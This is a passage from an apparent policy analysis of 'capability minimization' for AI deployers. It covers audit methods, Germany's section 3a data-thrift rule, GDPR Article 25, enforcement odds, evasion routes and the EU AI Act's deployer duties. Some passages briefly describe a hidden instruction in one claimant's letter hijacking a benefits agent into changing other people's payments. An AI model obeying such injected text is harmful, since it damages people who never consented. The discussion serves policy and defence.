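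The test shows whether a model uses an input, not whether the task needs it. The tax agency that used citizenship to look for childcare benefit fraud might well have passed, because changing the citizenship input could have changed many predictions. To discover that residence worked equally well, an auditor would have had to build or find another model. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) offers a partial solution by editing a model to work with fewer inputs, but this requires access to the model's internals. The paper also says it is unclear how an audit could verify data minimization, because nobody knows in advance which inputs a decision requires.

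An input that mattered only for the eviction letters, 0.5% of the office's mail, could change at most 0.5% of predictions. That is below the test's 1% level, so the input would count as unnecessary. The test also replaces only one input at a time, so it can reject both of two overlapping inputs even if the model needs one of them, because each can substitute for the other.

The auditor also needs realistic cases to send. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors of AI need at least the ability to query the model. *P2NIA* (2025) shows that this may not be enough, because an auditor who doesn't know what data the platform normally receives gets a biased estimate. An inspector who invented 1,000 tidy letters would probably conclude that the small language model was adequate. If the office supplied real letters instead, it might pick the most difficult ones. The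 inspector should therefore draw the letters at random from the office's mail.

An auditor could adapt the method to an AI agent by switching off one tool or data source at a time and counting the drafts that change. Language models often word the same answer differently between runs, so the auditor would first have to run the unchanged system twice. If 6% of drafts differ in substance between those two runs, and 6% differ when the agent loses access to medical records, the auditor has no evidence that the agent needs them.

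### Purposes that a program enforces

An organization can also have its software require a purpose for each request for a record, such as "answer a letter" or "investigate fraud", and check that purpose against a rule before releasing the data. A log records who asked, for what, and whether the software allowed it. In the benefits office, the drafting agent could open a claimant's file only while it was handling a letter from that claimant, and an auditor could compare the log with the list of letters.

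Borovits, Tamburri and Van Den Heuvel (2026), in *Privacy Engineering*, reviewed 90 studies from 2018 to early 2025 on how engineers put privacy rules into practice. They report that written policies are a poor guide to what software does when it runs. Studies of governance more often document roles and procedures than test whether a policy leads to something an auditor can verify, such as a rule the software enforces or an entry in a log. Data minimization and purpose limitation appear in the 90 studies only as secondary topics, so there is little evidence about how well purpose rules work in large organizations over several years.

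Logs record the purpose that a user states, which may not be the real one. A clerk curious about a neighbor can select "answer a letter", just as an agency can describe a disclosure as routine. Requiring a letter with a matching reference number would stop the clerk, but no check of this kind could establish that answering letters requires the claimant's medical history. Although a program can check permissions, access and the movement of data, the evidence that a purpose requires them still comes mostly from documents that the organization wrote.

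### What an AI auditor would need

ForHumanity's *Necessity Assessment*, a draft updated for 2026, comes close to the paperwork that capability minimization would require. ForHumanity is a nonprofit that writes criteria for auditing AI systems. On the form, an organization states whether an AI system is the only or best solution to a stated problem, and lists each rejected alternative in a table with the reason and the evidence. During development, the organization must "default to the simplest possible technological implementation", and convenience or lower cost doesn't justify anything more complex. If the system's performance later drops below that of a rejected alternative, the organization has to assess necessity again.

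These are sensible requirements, and the table of alternatives is much better than a general statement that the organization considered other options. But many of the answers are boxes to tick, such as yes or no to "Is this the simplest possible technological implementation?" The organization's own risk and ethics committees and a senior manager sign the form, although ForHumanity also calls for outside feedback and an annual external review.

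The draft's checklist also has some answers already filled in. It describes the problem as "chronically delinquent accounts" and the simplest implementation as a statistical model working on structured data. These answers apparently come from a system for finding customers who may fall behind on their bills. A busy office could leave them in place and produce a complete file that describes the wrong system.

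The form also doesn't mention the release of a smaller model that can do the job, which is the event most likely to make an AI system excessive. Its triggers for a new assessment include changes in the law, signs of bias, and pandemics. In the annual review, the organization checks whether the system still matches its description but isn't told to look for new alternatives.

An auditor of the benefits office would need at least five things, and the office could shape each of them:

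| Item | How the office could shape it | What would make this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Task statement | Describe the task so that only the preferred system fits | Use a description shared by many offices |
| Candidates tested | Compare the preferred system only with poor alternatives | Let the auditor add a candidate |
| Test results | Give the small model a careless prompt, or report its worst run | Keep every run, with its prompts and settings |
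| Standard and its date | Choose the number after seeing the scores | Send it to the regulator before testing |
| Usage logs | Record too little, or state vague purposes | Have the software write them and store a copy elsewhere |

The date of the standard matters because an office can choose an ordinary number dishonestly. In the letter-sorting example, an office that wants the frontier system can claim that it has always required 97.5%, which no other single system achieves. An auditor who first sees the standard alongside the results can't tell whether the office is lying.

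An office can also make a small model look inadequate by testing it repeatedly and reporting only a failure. Suppose the model's true accuracy exactly equals the standard. It will fall short on roughly half of all random samples of letters, so an office that draws three samples has about seven chances in eight of finding at least one that the model fails. The office can then leave the other samples out of the file. Because every number in the file would be genuine, the auditor would need the complete list of runs, preferably from the vendor's billing records, which the office doesn't control.

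Usage logs are the hardest of the five to fake, and they can show that the office got its forecast wrong. If the agent hasn't called its payment tool in six months, the office should have to explain why the tool is still there, though there may be a good reason, such as an emergency procedure. The logs are less useful for judging skill. They can show that the frontier model answered 100,000 letters, but they contain no drafts by the small model for comparison unless the office occasionally sends the small model a sample of the same letters.

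### Re-running the tests after the model has gone

A complaint may reach an auditor two or three years after the office bought its system. By then the vendor may have withdrawn both models, or changed them while keeping their names. An auditor can still run the postcode comparison if the office has kept the data and the program, but most offices rent their language models and have no copy of them.

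ForHumanity's form calls for an organization that retires a system to archive all its components so that others can reproduce its results. An office can archive its prompts, settings and test letters, but only the vendor can archive a closed model, and the vendor has a commercial interest in whether the test shows that customers need its most expensive product. A contract could require the vendor to keep each version available to auditors for, say, three years. Nobody knows what vendors would charge for this, and a small city would have little power to insist on it.

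The office can at least store the models' answers. If it tested two models on 1,000 letters, it could keep all 2,000 drafts, and an auditor could ask experienced clerks to mark them again without knowing which model wrote which. This would expose biased marking, but it couldn't show whether the small model would have passed with a better prompt. Using a poor prompt is probably the most common way to make a small model look inadequate.

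Keeping the letters conflicts with data minimization because they contain details of people's illnesses and debts. In its toolkit, the ICO tells organizations to delete training data they no longer need, but warns that they may then be unable to reproduce their results. It leaves them to balance the two. An office could remove names and addresses from a fixed sample, store the sample securely for auditors and record when it will be deleted. Removing details may make some letters easier or harder to answer, so the office should run its original tests on the edited versions.

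Open-weight models avoid part of the problem, because a regulator or a university can store a copy and run it years later with the same settings. A rule could require the office to include at least one open-weight model among the smaller candidates, even if it ends up renting a closed one. The auditor could then try better prompts on the rejected model and compare the results with the stored drafts from the model the office chose.

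## Penalties, exemptions and ways around the duty

An auditor who proves that the benefits office bought more capability than it needed still has to give the office a reason to care. The seventh premise of capability minimization is that penalties outweigh the gain from breach. An organization that thinks only about money will comply if

p × F > G

where p is the chance of a fine, F is the size of the fine, and G is what the organization gains by breaking the rule. For 17 years German law contained a duty very close to capability minimization, and F was zero.

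### Germany's duty to choose frugal systems

German legislators introduced "data thrift" (*Datensparsamkeit*) in privacy laws for online services in the 1990s, according to an essay published by the Humanistische Union, a civil rights organization. In 2001 they added it to the general Federal Data Protection Act as section 3a. That section applied until May 2018, when the GDPR and a new federal act replaced the old act.

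The 2009 wording of Germany's old data protection act, the *Bundesdatenschutzgesetz (BDSG)* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1990), required organizations to aim to use as little personal data as possible, both in handling the data and in "the selection and design of data processing systems". They also had to anonymize data, or replace names with codes, where the purpose allowed this and the effort was not disproportionate.

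Section 3a is the closest precedent for capability minimization because it applied to the decision about which system to buy, as well as to the data an organization then held, which is all an ordinary necessity rule covers. If two programs could manage a company's customer accounts and only one needed dates of birth, the company was supposed to prefer the other.

The same act listed the breaches that regulators could punish with a fine:

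| Breach | Largest ordinary fine |
|---|---|
| Failing to appoint a required data protection officer | €50,000 |
| Defying an enforceable order from the regulator | €50,000 |
| Collecting non-public personal data without authorization | €300,000 |
| Choosing a system that uses more personal data than necessary (section 3a) | None |

The legislators understood the seventh premise, since the act stated that a fine should exceed the offender's gain and allowed regulators to go above the listed maximum if necessary. But they left section 3a off the list of violations that could be fined. A regulator could still enforce it indirectly, by ordering a company to correct a violation or a technical defect and fining the company if it refused. A company could therefore ignore section 3a until it received such an order, and would not be fined for the years before.

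Because section 3a carried no fine, some lawyers also doubted that it was a duty at all. Kring (2019), in *Big Data und der Grundsatz der Zweckbindung im Datenschutzrecht*, lists four legal commentaries that considered it binding and three that denied this because it carried no sanction. The legislature's explanatory report on the 2009 revision said only that the section would keep its legal character as a "target", which Kring calls uninformative. The doubt probably also weakened the indirect route, since a company that received an order could argue that missing a target is not a violation.

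In March 2010 the conference of Germany's federal and state data protection regulators (Konferenz der Datenschutzbeauftragten des Bundes und der Länder) wrote in *Ein modernes Datenschutzrecht für das 21. Jahrhundert* that section 3a had had hardly any effect and that breaches had no consequences. Vendors often sold systems that collected more data than necessary or generated it as a by-product. The regulators asked for the power to punish breaches and for a right that individuals could invoke against organizations. A few months later the federation of German consumer organizations, vzbv (2010), also called for data thrift to become a binding norm.

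Regulators who ask for more power have an interest in describing the existing law as weak, and they offered no measurements. But both supporters and critics of data thrift agreed that section 3a had little legal force. Hannfried Leisterer, a researcher who thought data thrift was out of date, called the section a *Programmsatz*, a statement of policy, in HIIG's *The principle of ‘Datensparsamkeit’* (2015). Pohle, in *Kausalitäten, Korrelationen und Datenschutzrecht*, wanted to make it a "real" duty and described the existing version as a wish.

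### When the system comes first

Pohle also describes how an organization can get around the necessity requirement without acting in bad faith. There are usually several ways to achieve a given purpose, each needing a different amount of information, and data thrift requires the one that needs the least. But according to Pohle, even strict privacy lawyers had come to judge necessity relative to the technical system and process already in place. By that standard, dates of birth are necessary once a company has installed a system that can't work without them.

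The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose the benefits office spends a year building its work around a frontier agent. Its instructions to the agent run to thirty pages, its templates are written for an agent that has read the whole case file, and clerks no longer sort letters before the agent sees them. An inspector then substitutes a small model, which fails. The test is fair, but it shows that the small model can't do the job as the office has arranged it. The small model might have done the job with shorter instructions and letters sorted beforehand.

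An office acting in bad faith can evade the duty by setting a standard that only the largest model passes. For example, it could require the model to cite all the relevant regulations from memory in every draft, even though clerks have a searchable copy. Privacy regulators faced a similar problem when companies defined their services as "personalized" and then needed every user's browsing history to provide them.

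Statistical methods weakened the German necessity rule further. When people designed a procedure by reasoning about causes, they had to decide beforehand which facts mattered, and a regulator could object to the rest. When a program searches for correlations, nobody can tell which facts are useful until it has processed them all. Pohle concluded that practically everything counts as necessary before the analysis, and wanted a stronger section 3a to replace the rule that had lost its force. An office that buys a general-purpose assistant "to find out what it can do for us" similarly can't name the unnecessary abilities until it has tried them.

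### Adding a fine

Article 25 of the GDPR replaced section 3a with a duty that regulators can enforce. A controller must build the privacy principles, including minimization, into its processing, both when it chooses the means and when it uses them. Its default settings must restrict processing to the data needed for each purpose. JUSLINE's *Artikel 25 Datenschutz durch Technikgestaltung und durch datenschutzfreundliche Voreinstellungen* applies this limit to the extent of processing, the storage period and access to the data.

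A German chamber of commerce, the IHK, warns businesses in a leaflet that neglecting this duty can now cost them up to €10 million, or, for large companies, 2% of worldwide turnover if that is more. It adds that buyers of IT products had tended to neglect data protection but now have to consider it explicitly. The EU's own privacy supervisor, EDPS (2018), said that protection by design had become an enforceable legal obligation. Roßnagel and Geminn (2019), in *Evaluation der Datenschutz-Grundverordnung aus Verbrauchersicht*, a legal opinion for the consumer federation, count both the design duty and the sanctions among the GDPR's improvements for consumers.

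The new duty is also more qualified than the old one. Section 3a set the goal of using as little personal data as possible, while Article 25 requires "appropriate" measures, taking account of the state of the art, the cost, and the risk to people. Winau, Kaiser and colleagues point out in *Datenschutz durch Technikgestaltung und unternehmerische Strategie in der Digitalwirtschaft* that a rule about risk has to be abstract, so companies have to work out what it requires of them.

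Legislators drafting a duty for AI would face the same trade-off. A duty to "use the least capable system possible" is ambitious, but a judge would hesitate to fine anybody for falling short of it. It is easier to attach a fine to a duty to "take appropriate measures to avoid unnecessary capability", but the office could then argue about what was appropriate.

A German case shows how long that argument can take. In 2019 Berlin's regulator fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen about €14.5 million under Articles 5 and 25. The company kept tenants' records in an archive that could not delete what it no longer needed, a clear example of a badly chosen system. A Berlin court dropped the case in 2021 because of defects in the regulator's decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a regulator may fine a company without identifying the manager at fault, but only if the company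 acted intentionally or negligently. By then, four years after the fine, the courts had still not settled whether Deutsche Wohnen had to pay.

### How often a fine follows

Fines imposed mainly for breaches of minimization are hard to count, because regulators often find several violations at once and set one amount for all of them. In the cases already described, the French railway was fined nothing, the Dutch tax agency €2.75 million, and Amazon in France €15 million, reduced from €32 million on appeal.

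Fines can be large enough to matter. In September 2026 Ireland's regulator fined Google €403 million over its handling of location data, more than 2,000 times the French maximum of 2017. The chance of a fine has risen much less. The campaign group noyb calculated from regulators' statistics that, on average, 1.3% of their cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. That figure somewhat understates enforcement, since some complaints are mistaken and regulators settle others by getting the company to change, but it also leaves out most breaches, which never become a case.

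Regulators have tried to become more consistent about when to fine. In September 2026 the EDPB, the board on which the EU's national privacy regulators sit, adopted guidelines with five steps and opened them for comment until 13 November. Applied to a benefits office that used a frontier model without needing it, and assuming an AI law with similar rules, they would work roughly as follows:

1. The regulator checks that the law allows a fine for this kind of breach. Section 3a would have failed here.
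2. It checks whether it may fine this particular organization. The GDPR lets each country decide whether regulators can fine public bodies, and German law generally rules it out, so a German benefits office would escape at this step.
3. It asks whether the breach was intentional or negligent. An office that never tried a smaller model was probably negligent. One that ran a fair test and misjudged the result may not have been.
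4. It weighs aggravating and mitigating factors. A minor breach generally leads to a reprimand at most, while for any other breach there is a strong presumption in favor of a fine.
5. It considers whether a fine would be effective, proportionate and dissuasive in this case.

Most breaches of capability minimization would probably drop out at the fourth step. If the frontier model wrote good letters and nobody attacked it, the office harmed no one, and a regulator would find it hard to call the breach serious. Breaches would be serious when something went wrong, and laws on negligence or security would often apply to those cases anyway. Giving an agent a payment tool it doesn't use is a better candidate for a fine, because the regulator can describe the danger without waiting for an accident.

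### What an inspector's time allows

The chance of a fine also depends on how long an inspection takes. Suppose an inspector tests whether the benefits office needed its frontier model by comparing 1,000 drafts from that model with 1,000 from a smaller one. If a clerk needs five minutes to mark each draft, marking all 2,000 takes about 167 hours. A regulator with ten full-time inspectors, each working 1,600 hours a year, could carry out about 96 such inspections. If the law covers 10,000 offices, it could inspect just under 1% of them each year.

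In the letter-sorting example, the office saved $8,560 a year by using the frontier system instead of the small model that a 90% standard would have required. With a 1% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $856,000 to make compliance cheaper. No court would consider a fine that large proportionate for an office that spent $1,500 on AI and made unusually few sorting errors.

Checking permissions is much faster. If an inspector needs one hour to compare an agent's list of tools with its usage logs, the same ten people could visit all 10,000 offices every year and have time left over. Leaving an unnecessary payment tool switched on saves little, perhaps an hour of an administrator's time, so a fine of a few hundred dollars would be enough. On these figures, a duty about tools and data has an advantage of more than a thousandfold over a duty about skill, even if the assumptions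 are quite far off.

Fining a public office also takes money from the people the rule is meant to protect. Claimants would gain more from an order to switch off the payment tool, with a fine only if the office ignored it. The old German act used this indirect route. Such an order would work better for a visible tool than it did for a vague target, because both sides would know whether the office had obeyed.

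### Consent and defaults

Organizations that want more data than they need often ask people to consent. In *Datensparsamkeit oder Datenreichtum*, Roßnagel, Friedewald and colleagues (2017), from a German research network on privacy, defend consent in principle. They argue that data thrift restrains organizations and was never meant to require self-denial from individuals. Somebody who freely chooses a language course tailored to their mistakes is exercising the self-determination that privacy law protects.

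People often have little choice about whether to consent. In 2010 the Konferenz called for genuine consent in place of de facto compulsion. The old German act did forbid companies to make certain contracts conditional on consent to advertising, and breaches carried a fine of up to €300,000. Pohle thinks consent is a fiction in most cases, but that the law has to maintain it because the alternative is to stop treating people as capable of deciding for themselves.

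Lawyers also disagreed about whether consent could lift the necessity requirement. Some German commentators held that clear enough consent could allow an organization to collect data it didn't need. Kring replies that the organization hardly needs this argument, since it can define its purpose so broadly that the data become necessary anyway. The broad purposes that American agencies wrote for themselves had the same effect.

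An AI deployer could use consent in the same way to avoid the duty. The benefits office could add a box to its claim form that reads "I agree to the use of advanced AI to improve my service." Few people who need money for rent would refuse. But consent is an even weaker justification here than in privacy law. A claimant who shares too much data mostly exposes herself, but if a stranger's letter hijacks the agent, the agent may change the payments of other people, whom her signature doesn't protect or bind.

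Defaults have a similar effect. Suppose the vendor of the city's word processor adds a frontier assistant to the standard license and switches it on for all staff. Nobody at the benefits office chose it, tested it or compared it with a smaller one. Switching it off saves no money, because the license costs the same either way.

The Konferenz had seen that manufacturers often ignored privacy when they designed hardware and software, because German data protection law placed its duties on the organizations that used a product rather than on its maker. Protections added later were frequently inadequate and expensive. Article 25 still binds the controller and puts only indirect pressure on the manufacturer. A duty on AI deployers would have the same gap, and it would matter more because a few vendors supply most offices and decide which model handles a clerk's request.

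Routing offers a less obvious version of the same way around the duty. In the earlier example, the small model sorted the 80,000 letters it could classify with enough confidence and passed the other 20,000 to the frontier system. If the office requires near-certainty before the small model may answer, the router might pass on 97,000. The office could still truthfully say that every letter goes to the small model first and that the frontier system receives only uncertain ones. Similarly, a website can offer visitors a choice about tracking but hide the option to refuse three screens down.

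An inspector can catch this by checking what share of requests reach the frontier system, which should appear on the vendor's bill. Catching it is harder if the vendor runs the router and charges one price for the whole service. A vendor that earns more from frontier requests also has a reason to set the threshold high.

### Exemptions

Some exemptions from minimization are deliberate and sensible. The American health privacy rule, issued under a 1996 law known as HIPAA, generally limits hospitals and insurers to the "minimum necessary" health information. The limit doesn't apply when a doctor requests a patient's records for treatment, or when another provider sends them for that purpose. An emergency doctor can't know beforehand which old allergy will matter, and a patient might die if a clerk withheld part of the file to comply with the rule.

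The exemption also removes much of a hospital's main business from the rule, leaving it to govern matters such as billing and administration. Hospitals would seek a similar exemption for diagnosis from a duty of capability minimization, and the Swedish mammography trial would support their case. Courts, police forces and tax offices would each have a serious argument for exemption too. If a legislature accepted them all, the duty would cover only trivial uses.

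An exemption for small deployers would have to depend on something other than staff numbers, such as the number of people affected or the payments an agent can change. The old German act required companies to register automated processing with the regulator, but exempted a company if, as a rule, no more than nine people regularly handled personal data and it had the customers' consent or needed the data for a contract. Staff numbers were a rough but reasonable measure of how much damage a company could do, but they no longer work for AI agents, because a company with three employees can run several hundred of them.

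An emergency exemption is the one most likely to grow. Suppose new benefit rules take effect in April and the office receives twice as many letters as usual. It declares an emergency, replaces its drafting model with a frontier agent and lets the agent adjust payments directly. By July the backlog is gone, but the office has moved four clerks to other work and can't go back without falling behind again. It has a genuine reason to extend the exemption until the end of the year, and another rule change the following April could give it a reason to extend it again.

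An end date alone wouldn't prevent this, because the office can renew it. The office would also need to keep the old arrangement working, for example by letting the small model draft a sample of letters throughout the emergency. This would cost a little each month, and a busy office would be tempted to skip it.

### New labels

Anonymous data fall outside privacy law, so an organization can escape minimization by declaring its data anonymous. Legislators intended this up to a point. Section 3a required anonymization where possible and, as an incentive, anonymized data were exempt from the rest of the act. Pohle calls this a permitted "flight from data protection" and reports that the hopes for it are now considered to have failed.

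The problem is the definition of anonymous data. Under the old German act, data counted as anonymous if linking them to a person would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labor. That depends on the tools available to whoever makes the attempt. Roßnagel and colleagues explain that as analysis improves, an unchanged file can go from anonymous to personal within a few years. Re-identification experiments by Ganesh and colleagues suggest that data labeled anonymous can be far from anonymous in fact.

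AI vendors could relabel their products at least as easily. If the duty applied to "agents", a vendor could sell a "drafting assistant" that prepares every payment change and asks a clerk to press a button. A clerk who presses it 400 times a day decides in name only. If the duty exempted "small models", a vendor could connect twenty models below the size limit into a system that does what the large one did. If the duty relied on a list of frontier models, a vendor could release a slightly altered version of a listed model under a new name before the regulator updated the list.

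These labels appeal to legislators because they are easy to apply. A definition based on what the system can do, such as changing a payment without a separate check, is harder to escape by renaming the product, but it takes more work to apply, and regulators would sometimes get it wrong.

### Changing the law

Companies can also ask legislators to weaken the duty. In late 2016, two German leaders attacked data thrift within three weeks of each other. According to Roßnagel and colleagues, Vice-Chancellor Sigmar Gabriel called for a final farewell to the classic idea of data protection, arguing that minimizing data was roughly the opposite of big data's business model. Chancellor Angela Merkel told her party that data thrift belonged to the last century. Both worried mainly that German companies would fall behind American ones that faced looser rules.

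Roßnagel and colleagues reply that the politicians had misunderstood the principle, which limits data about identifiable people and does not apply to weather data, machine data or properly anonymized medical data. The conflict arises mainly for businesses that observe particular people to predict or influence their behavior. This is a good answer for a car factory but a weaker one for a company that trains a language model on text written by and about millions of people.

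They also argue that politicians couldn't abolish data thrift. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data and allows only necessary and proportionate restrictions, and changing the Charter would take a unanimous decision. Germany's constitutional court derives a similar right from the guarantee of human dignity, which the German constitution does not allow to be amended.

A legislature can narrow the data minimization principle without changing its wording. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would make clear that information about a person is not personal data for an organization that has no reasonable means of identifying that person, even if somebody else could. The minimization principle in Article 5(1)(c) would then not apply to that organization's use of the information.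 Another amendment would confirm that developers may rely on their "legitimate interests" to process personal data for AI, subject to safeguards that include minimization.

Capability minimization would have much less protection. No constitution gives people a right to be served by the least capable adequate AI system. A legislature could repeal the duty by a simple majority, and opponents would reuse the arguments of 2016 almost unchanged, replacing "big data" with "frontier AI". The duty would be safer where it rests on an existing right. For example, a rule that keeps an agent out of medical records it doesn't need is already part of data protection, and would survive the repeal of an AI law.

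### What changed with few fines

If fines were the only thing that made organizations comply, section 3a should have changed nothing. Roßnagel and colleagues give several examples of frugal design from the years when it was in force, or from companies with no connection to it:

- Germany's electronic identity card lets people prove online that they are adults without revealing their date of birth.
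- German carmakers and their suppliers made a joint commitment in 2016 on privacy in connected cars, including two principles related to data thrift.
- Apple analyzes customer data with differential privacy, a mathematical technique that adds random noise so that the results reveal little about any one person.

Similarly, a company that charges every customer a flat monthly fee doesn't need to record how long each one used the service.

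It is hard to say how much of this the law caused. The state built the identity card itself, the carmakers promised something that regulators might otherwise have imposed, and Apple sells privacy as a feature. Roßnagel and colleagues concede that companies had hardly built the available privacy tools into their services, and that customers were seldom willing to pay for a service that collected less. Their examples do show that, contrary to what critics of data thrift had tended to assume, engineers could often achieve the same purpose with less data once someone made that the goal.

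Organizations also have reasons of their own to collect less. A company that keeps fewer records loses less when thieves break in. According to Roßnagel and colleagues, studies have found that people trust a service more if it collects only what it evidently needs, and are more likely to enter false information if it seems to collect too much. Similarly, claimants at the benefits office who suspect that an AI agent reads everything in their file may leave an illness out of their letters and then receive the wrong payment.

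Legal duties can strengthen such motives inside an organization. A data protection officer who objects to an unnecessary question on a form is more likely to win if she can cite a statute, especially one that carries a fine. Winau and colleagues use game theory to examine how the risk of fines and liability could reinforce companies' existing motivation toward good privacy design. On this view, a fine only has to tip the decision in organizations where somebody is already arguing for restraint, even if it doesn't satisfy p × F > G for the worst offender.

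The American record offers some support for a modest duty. Federal agencies gave up some disclosures and record systems when they had to state their purposes or review their files, though these were of little value to them. A modest duty might well be enough to get a benefits office to switch off an unused payment tool, which is also of little value to it. But nothing in the history of section 3a suggests that the office would give up a frontier model that saves it $8,560 a year because a statute required it to aim for less.

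## Forms the duty could take

The duty could take at least six forms, which differ most in who has to prove what. A legislator who can't require the benefits office to choose a less capable model could still regulate the tools its agent can use, or change who pays for harm the agent causes.

| Design | Who must comply | What they must show, and to whom | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty | Every deployer | That no less capable system was adequate, to a regulator on request | An order or a fine |
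| Written necessity case | Public bodies, and anyone using AI for high-stakes decisions | A published comparison with alternatives, before the purchase | No contract, or a void one |
| Limits on autonomy and access | Developers, deployers and cloud platforms | Lists of permissions and usage logs, to an inspector | An order to remove the permission, then a fine |
| Smaller model first | An organization that adopts the policy | A logged reason for using a larger model, to its own managers | Whatever the managers decide |
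| Liability that rises with capability | Mainly companies that create and host AI | Nothing, unless they want lighter liability | Damages after harm |
| Fixed prohibitions | Anyone who sells or uses a named system for a named purpose | Nothing in advance | A fine or an order to stop |

### What AI law already requires of deployers

The European Union's AI Act regulates deployers mainly by what they use AI for. For high-risk uses, such as deciding who is eligible for benefits, Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Under Article 27, public bodies and some companies must also assess the risks to people's fundamental rights before they first use such a system. They have to describe how they will use it, whom it may harm and how staff will oversee it.

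Neither article requires a comparison with a weaker system. The same duties apply to a small model and a frontier agent that assess eligibility, and an office could comply fully without trying the small one.

Deployers also have more time before these duties apply. The original date was 2 August 2026, but companies and governments complained that the technical standards for showing compliance weren't ready. In July the EU published an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Commission had wanted to tie the start to the readiness of the standards, but the final text sets fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*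 (2026).

Cooley also lists 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Under the Act's transitional rules, that date applies only to systems already on the market when the duties begin, so a benefits office that buys a new system in 2028 can't wait until then to comply.

The Omnibus softened deployers' duty to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, which had applied since February 2025. Under the new wording, the Commission and national governments are instead to support deployers in doing so. Legislators who retreat from a training requirement within a year and a half seem unlikely to impose a much harder duty on everybody.

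### A general duty on every deployer

A general duty would require any deployer to show, if a regulator asked, that no less capable system would have been adequate. A legislator who wanted this design for safety reasons would have to accept all seven premises. The closest precedent, Germany's section 3a, carried no fine and had hardly any effect.

A fine would not solve the problem of testing costs, which fall hardest on small organizations. Suppose a village council answers 2,000 letters a year with a frontier model at $0.015 a letter, or $30 a year. To find out whether a small model would do, it tests both models on 200 letters. If a clerk takes five minutes to mark each of the 400 drafts, the marking takes about 33 hours. At $30 an hour, the test costs $1,000, which is more than the council would spend on the frontier model in 30 years.

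The regulator could test models on common tasks for small organizations and publish a list of adequate ones, so that a council could choose from the list without further proof. Such relief has some precedent. The AI Act already gives small and medium-sized companies simpler paperwork and, according to Cooley, the Omnibus extended this to somewhat larger ones. But a list would help only with tasks that many organizations share.

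Falling prices are weakening another argument opponents could make, that price makes the duty unnecessary because people seldom pay for a frontier model without a reason. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI of the same quality became more than 280 times cheaper to use in the two years to late 2024. At that rate, the performance for which the benefits office now pays $1,500 a year would cost about $5 two years later, and the possible saving would be too small for any manager to test smaller models.

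Falling prices also weaken the case for the duty. If the price falls because each letter takes less computation, there is less waste to prevent. The price doesn't include harm to people outside the sale, such as a claimant whose payment stops because of a hidden instruction in somebody else's letter. But that harm depends mostly on what the agent can access, and a legislator can regulate access without imposing a duty that covers every choice of model.

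### A written case before the purchase

A narrower law could cover only public purchases and high-stakes uses. Before signing a contract, the buyer would publish a short document stating the task, the performance standard, the alternatives considered and why each was inadequate.

France has a voluntary text along these lines. AFNOR's *Référentiel général pour l'IA frugale*, also known as AFNOR SPEC 2314, came out in 2024 from France's standards organization. More than a hundred people worked on it between January and June of that year, at the initiative of the ecology ministry. A frugal AI service, as they define it, meets three conditions:

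- Somebody has demonstrated that the objective requires AI and that a less resource-hungry solution would not do.
- The producer, the provider and the customer follow good practices that reduce the service's environmental impact.
- They have questioned the uses and needs beforehand, with the aim of staying within planetary boundaries, which are estimates of how much disruption the Earth's natural systems can tolerate.

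AFNOR distinguishes frugality from efficiency. An efficient system achieves a fixed result with fewer resources, while a frugal service may also accept a lower result that is good enough. Capability minimization is closer to efficiency, because the office keeps its standard fixed and looks for the least capable system that meets it. To be frugal in AFNOR's sense, the office would also have to ask whether it needed a standard that high.

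To compare two systems, AFNOR adds up the environmental cost of each over a year:

annual cost = a × x + b + c × y

Here a is the cost of answering one request, x is the number of requests, b is the cost of training plus other fixed costs, c is the cost of retraining the system once, and y is the number of retrainings. Training costs include failed attempts. Customers who share a model divide its training cost in proportion to their requests.

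Suppose the benefits office compares models by electricity use. Training its own small model takes 500 kilowatt-hours (kWh), retraining it once takes 100 kWh, and sorting 100,000 letters at 0.1 watt-hours each takes 10 kWh, for a total of 610 kWh in the first year. A rented frontier model might use 3 watt-hours per letter, or 300 kWh, plus 50 kWh as the office's share of its training. The larger model would then use less electricity, at 350 kWh. If the office rented an existing small model instead of training one, the small model would probably use far less than the frontier model.

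*General framework for frugal AI*, an English summary by Ecolab, the ecology ministry's innovation lab, sets out six steps for a project. The team questions the need, lists every possible solution (including ones without AI), and assesses each one's environmental impact over its whole life. It then uses the results in its decisions, monitors how people actually use the system, and adjusts everyone's responsibilities.

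The first two steps could matter more than the choice of model. The benefits office might find that 30,000 of its 100,000 letters are only about when the next payment will arrive. It could prevent most of these by printing the date on the decision notice, a fix it would not have found by comparing three AI systems.

AFNOR's text has no legal force. AFNOR offers it as a basis for environmental criteria in purchasing, including by public bodies, but says nobody should present it as a French standard. The text excludes social and ethical questions, so it would not help an office decide whether an agent should read medical evidence. Under the text, an organization that wants to call its service frugal should publish a quantitative environmental assessment, the practices it adopted and a list of likely indirect harms, but there is no penalty for making the claim without them.

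There is little evidence of how widely organizations use the text. Ecolab's *Digital ecological footprint* lists nine press articles about it and asks users to send in their experiences, but gives no number of users and no example of a buyer that chose a simpler system as a result. European standards bodies have started preliminary work on the same subject, which is a sign that specialists are interested but not yet that organizations are using the text.

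The privacy record suggests that a mandatory version could turn into a form that people fill in after making the decision. But public purchasing has an advantage over privacy notices, because losing bidders have a financial reason to complain and many countries let them challenge an award. When an American agency wrote a routine use too broadly, nobody with any power had a reason to complain. If a company that sells small models lost a contract to a frontier vendor, such a company could rerun the office's test with a better prompt, at its own expense. A challenge would be worthwhile for a shared contract covering hundreds of offices, but not for a single $1,500 purchase.

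In Europe, the obvious place for the written case is the AI Act's Article 27 assessment, which would need only one more question, about the less capable systems the deployer had tried. But the Act sets no maximum fine for deployers that breach Article 27, although it sets one for Article 26, so member states would have to set the penalty.

Legislators still accept narrow necessity tests. The Commission had proposed relaxing the conditions for using sensitive personal data to detect bias in AI systems. During the Omnibus negotiations, according to Cooley, Parliament and the member states restored the requirement that such use be strictly necessary.

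### Limits on autonomy and access

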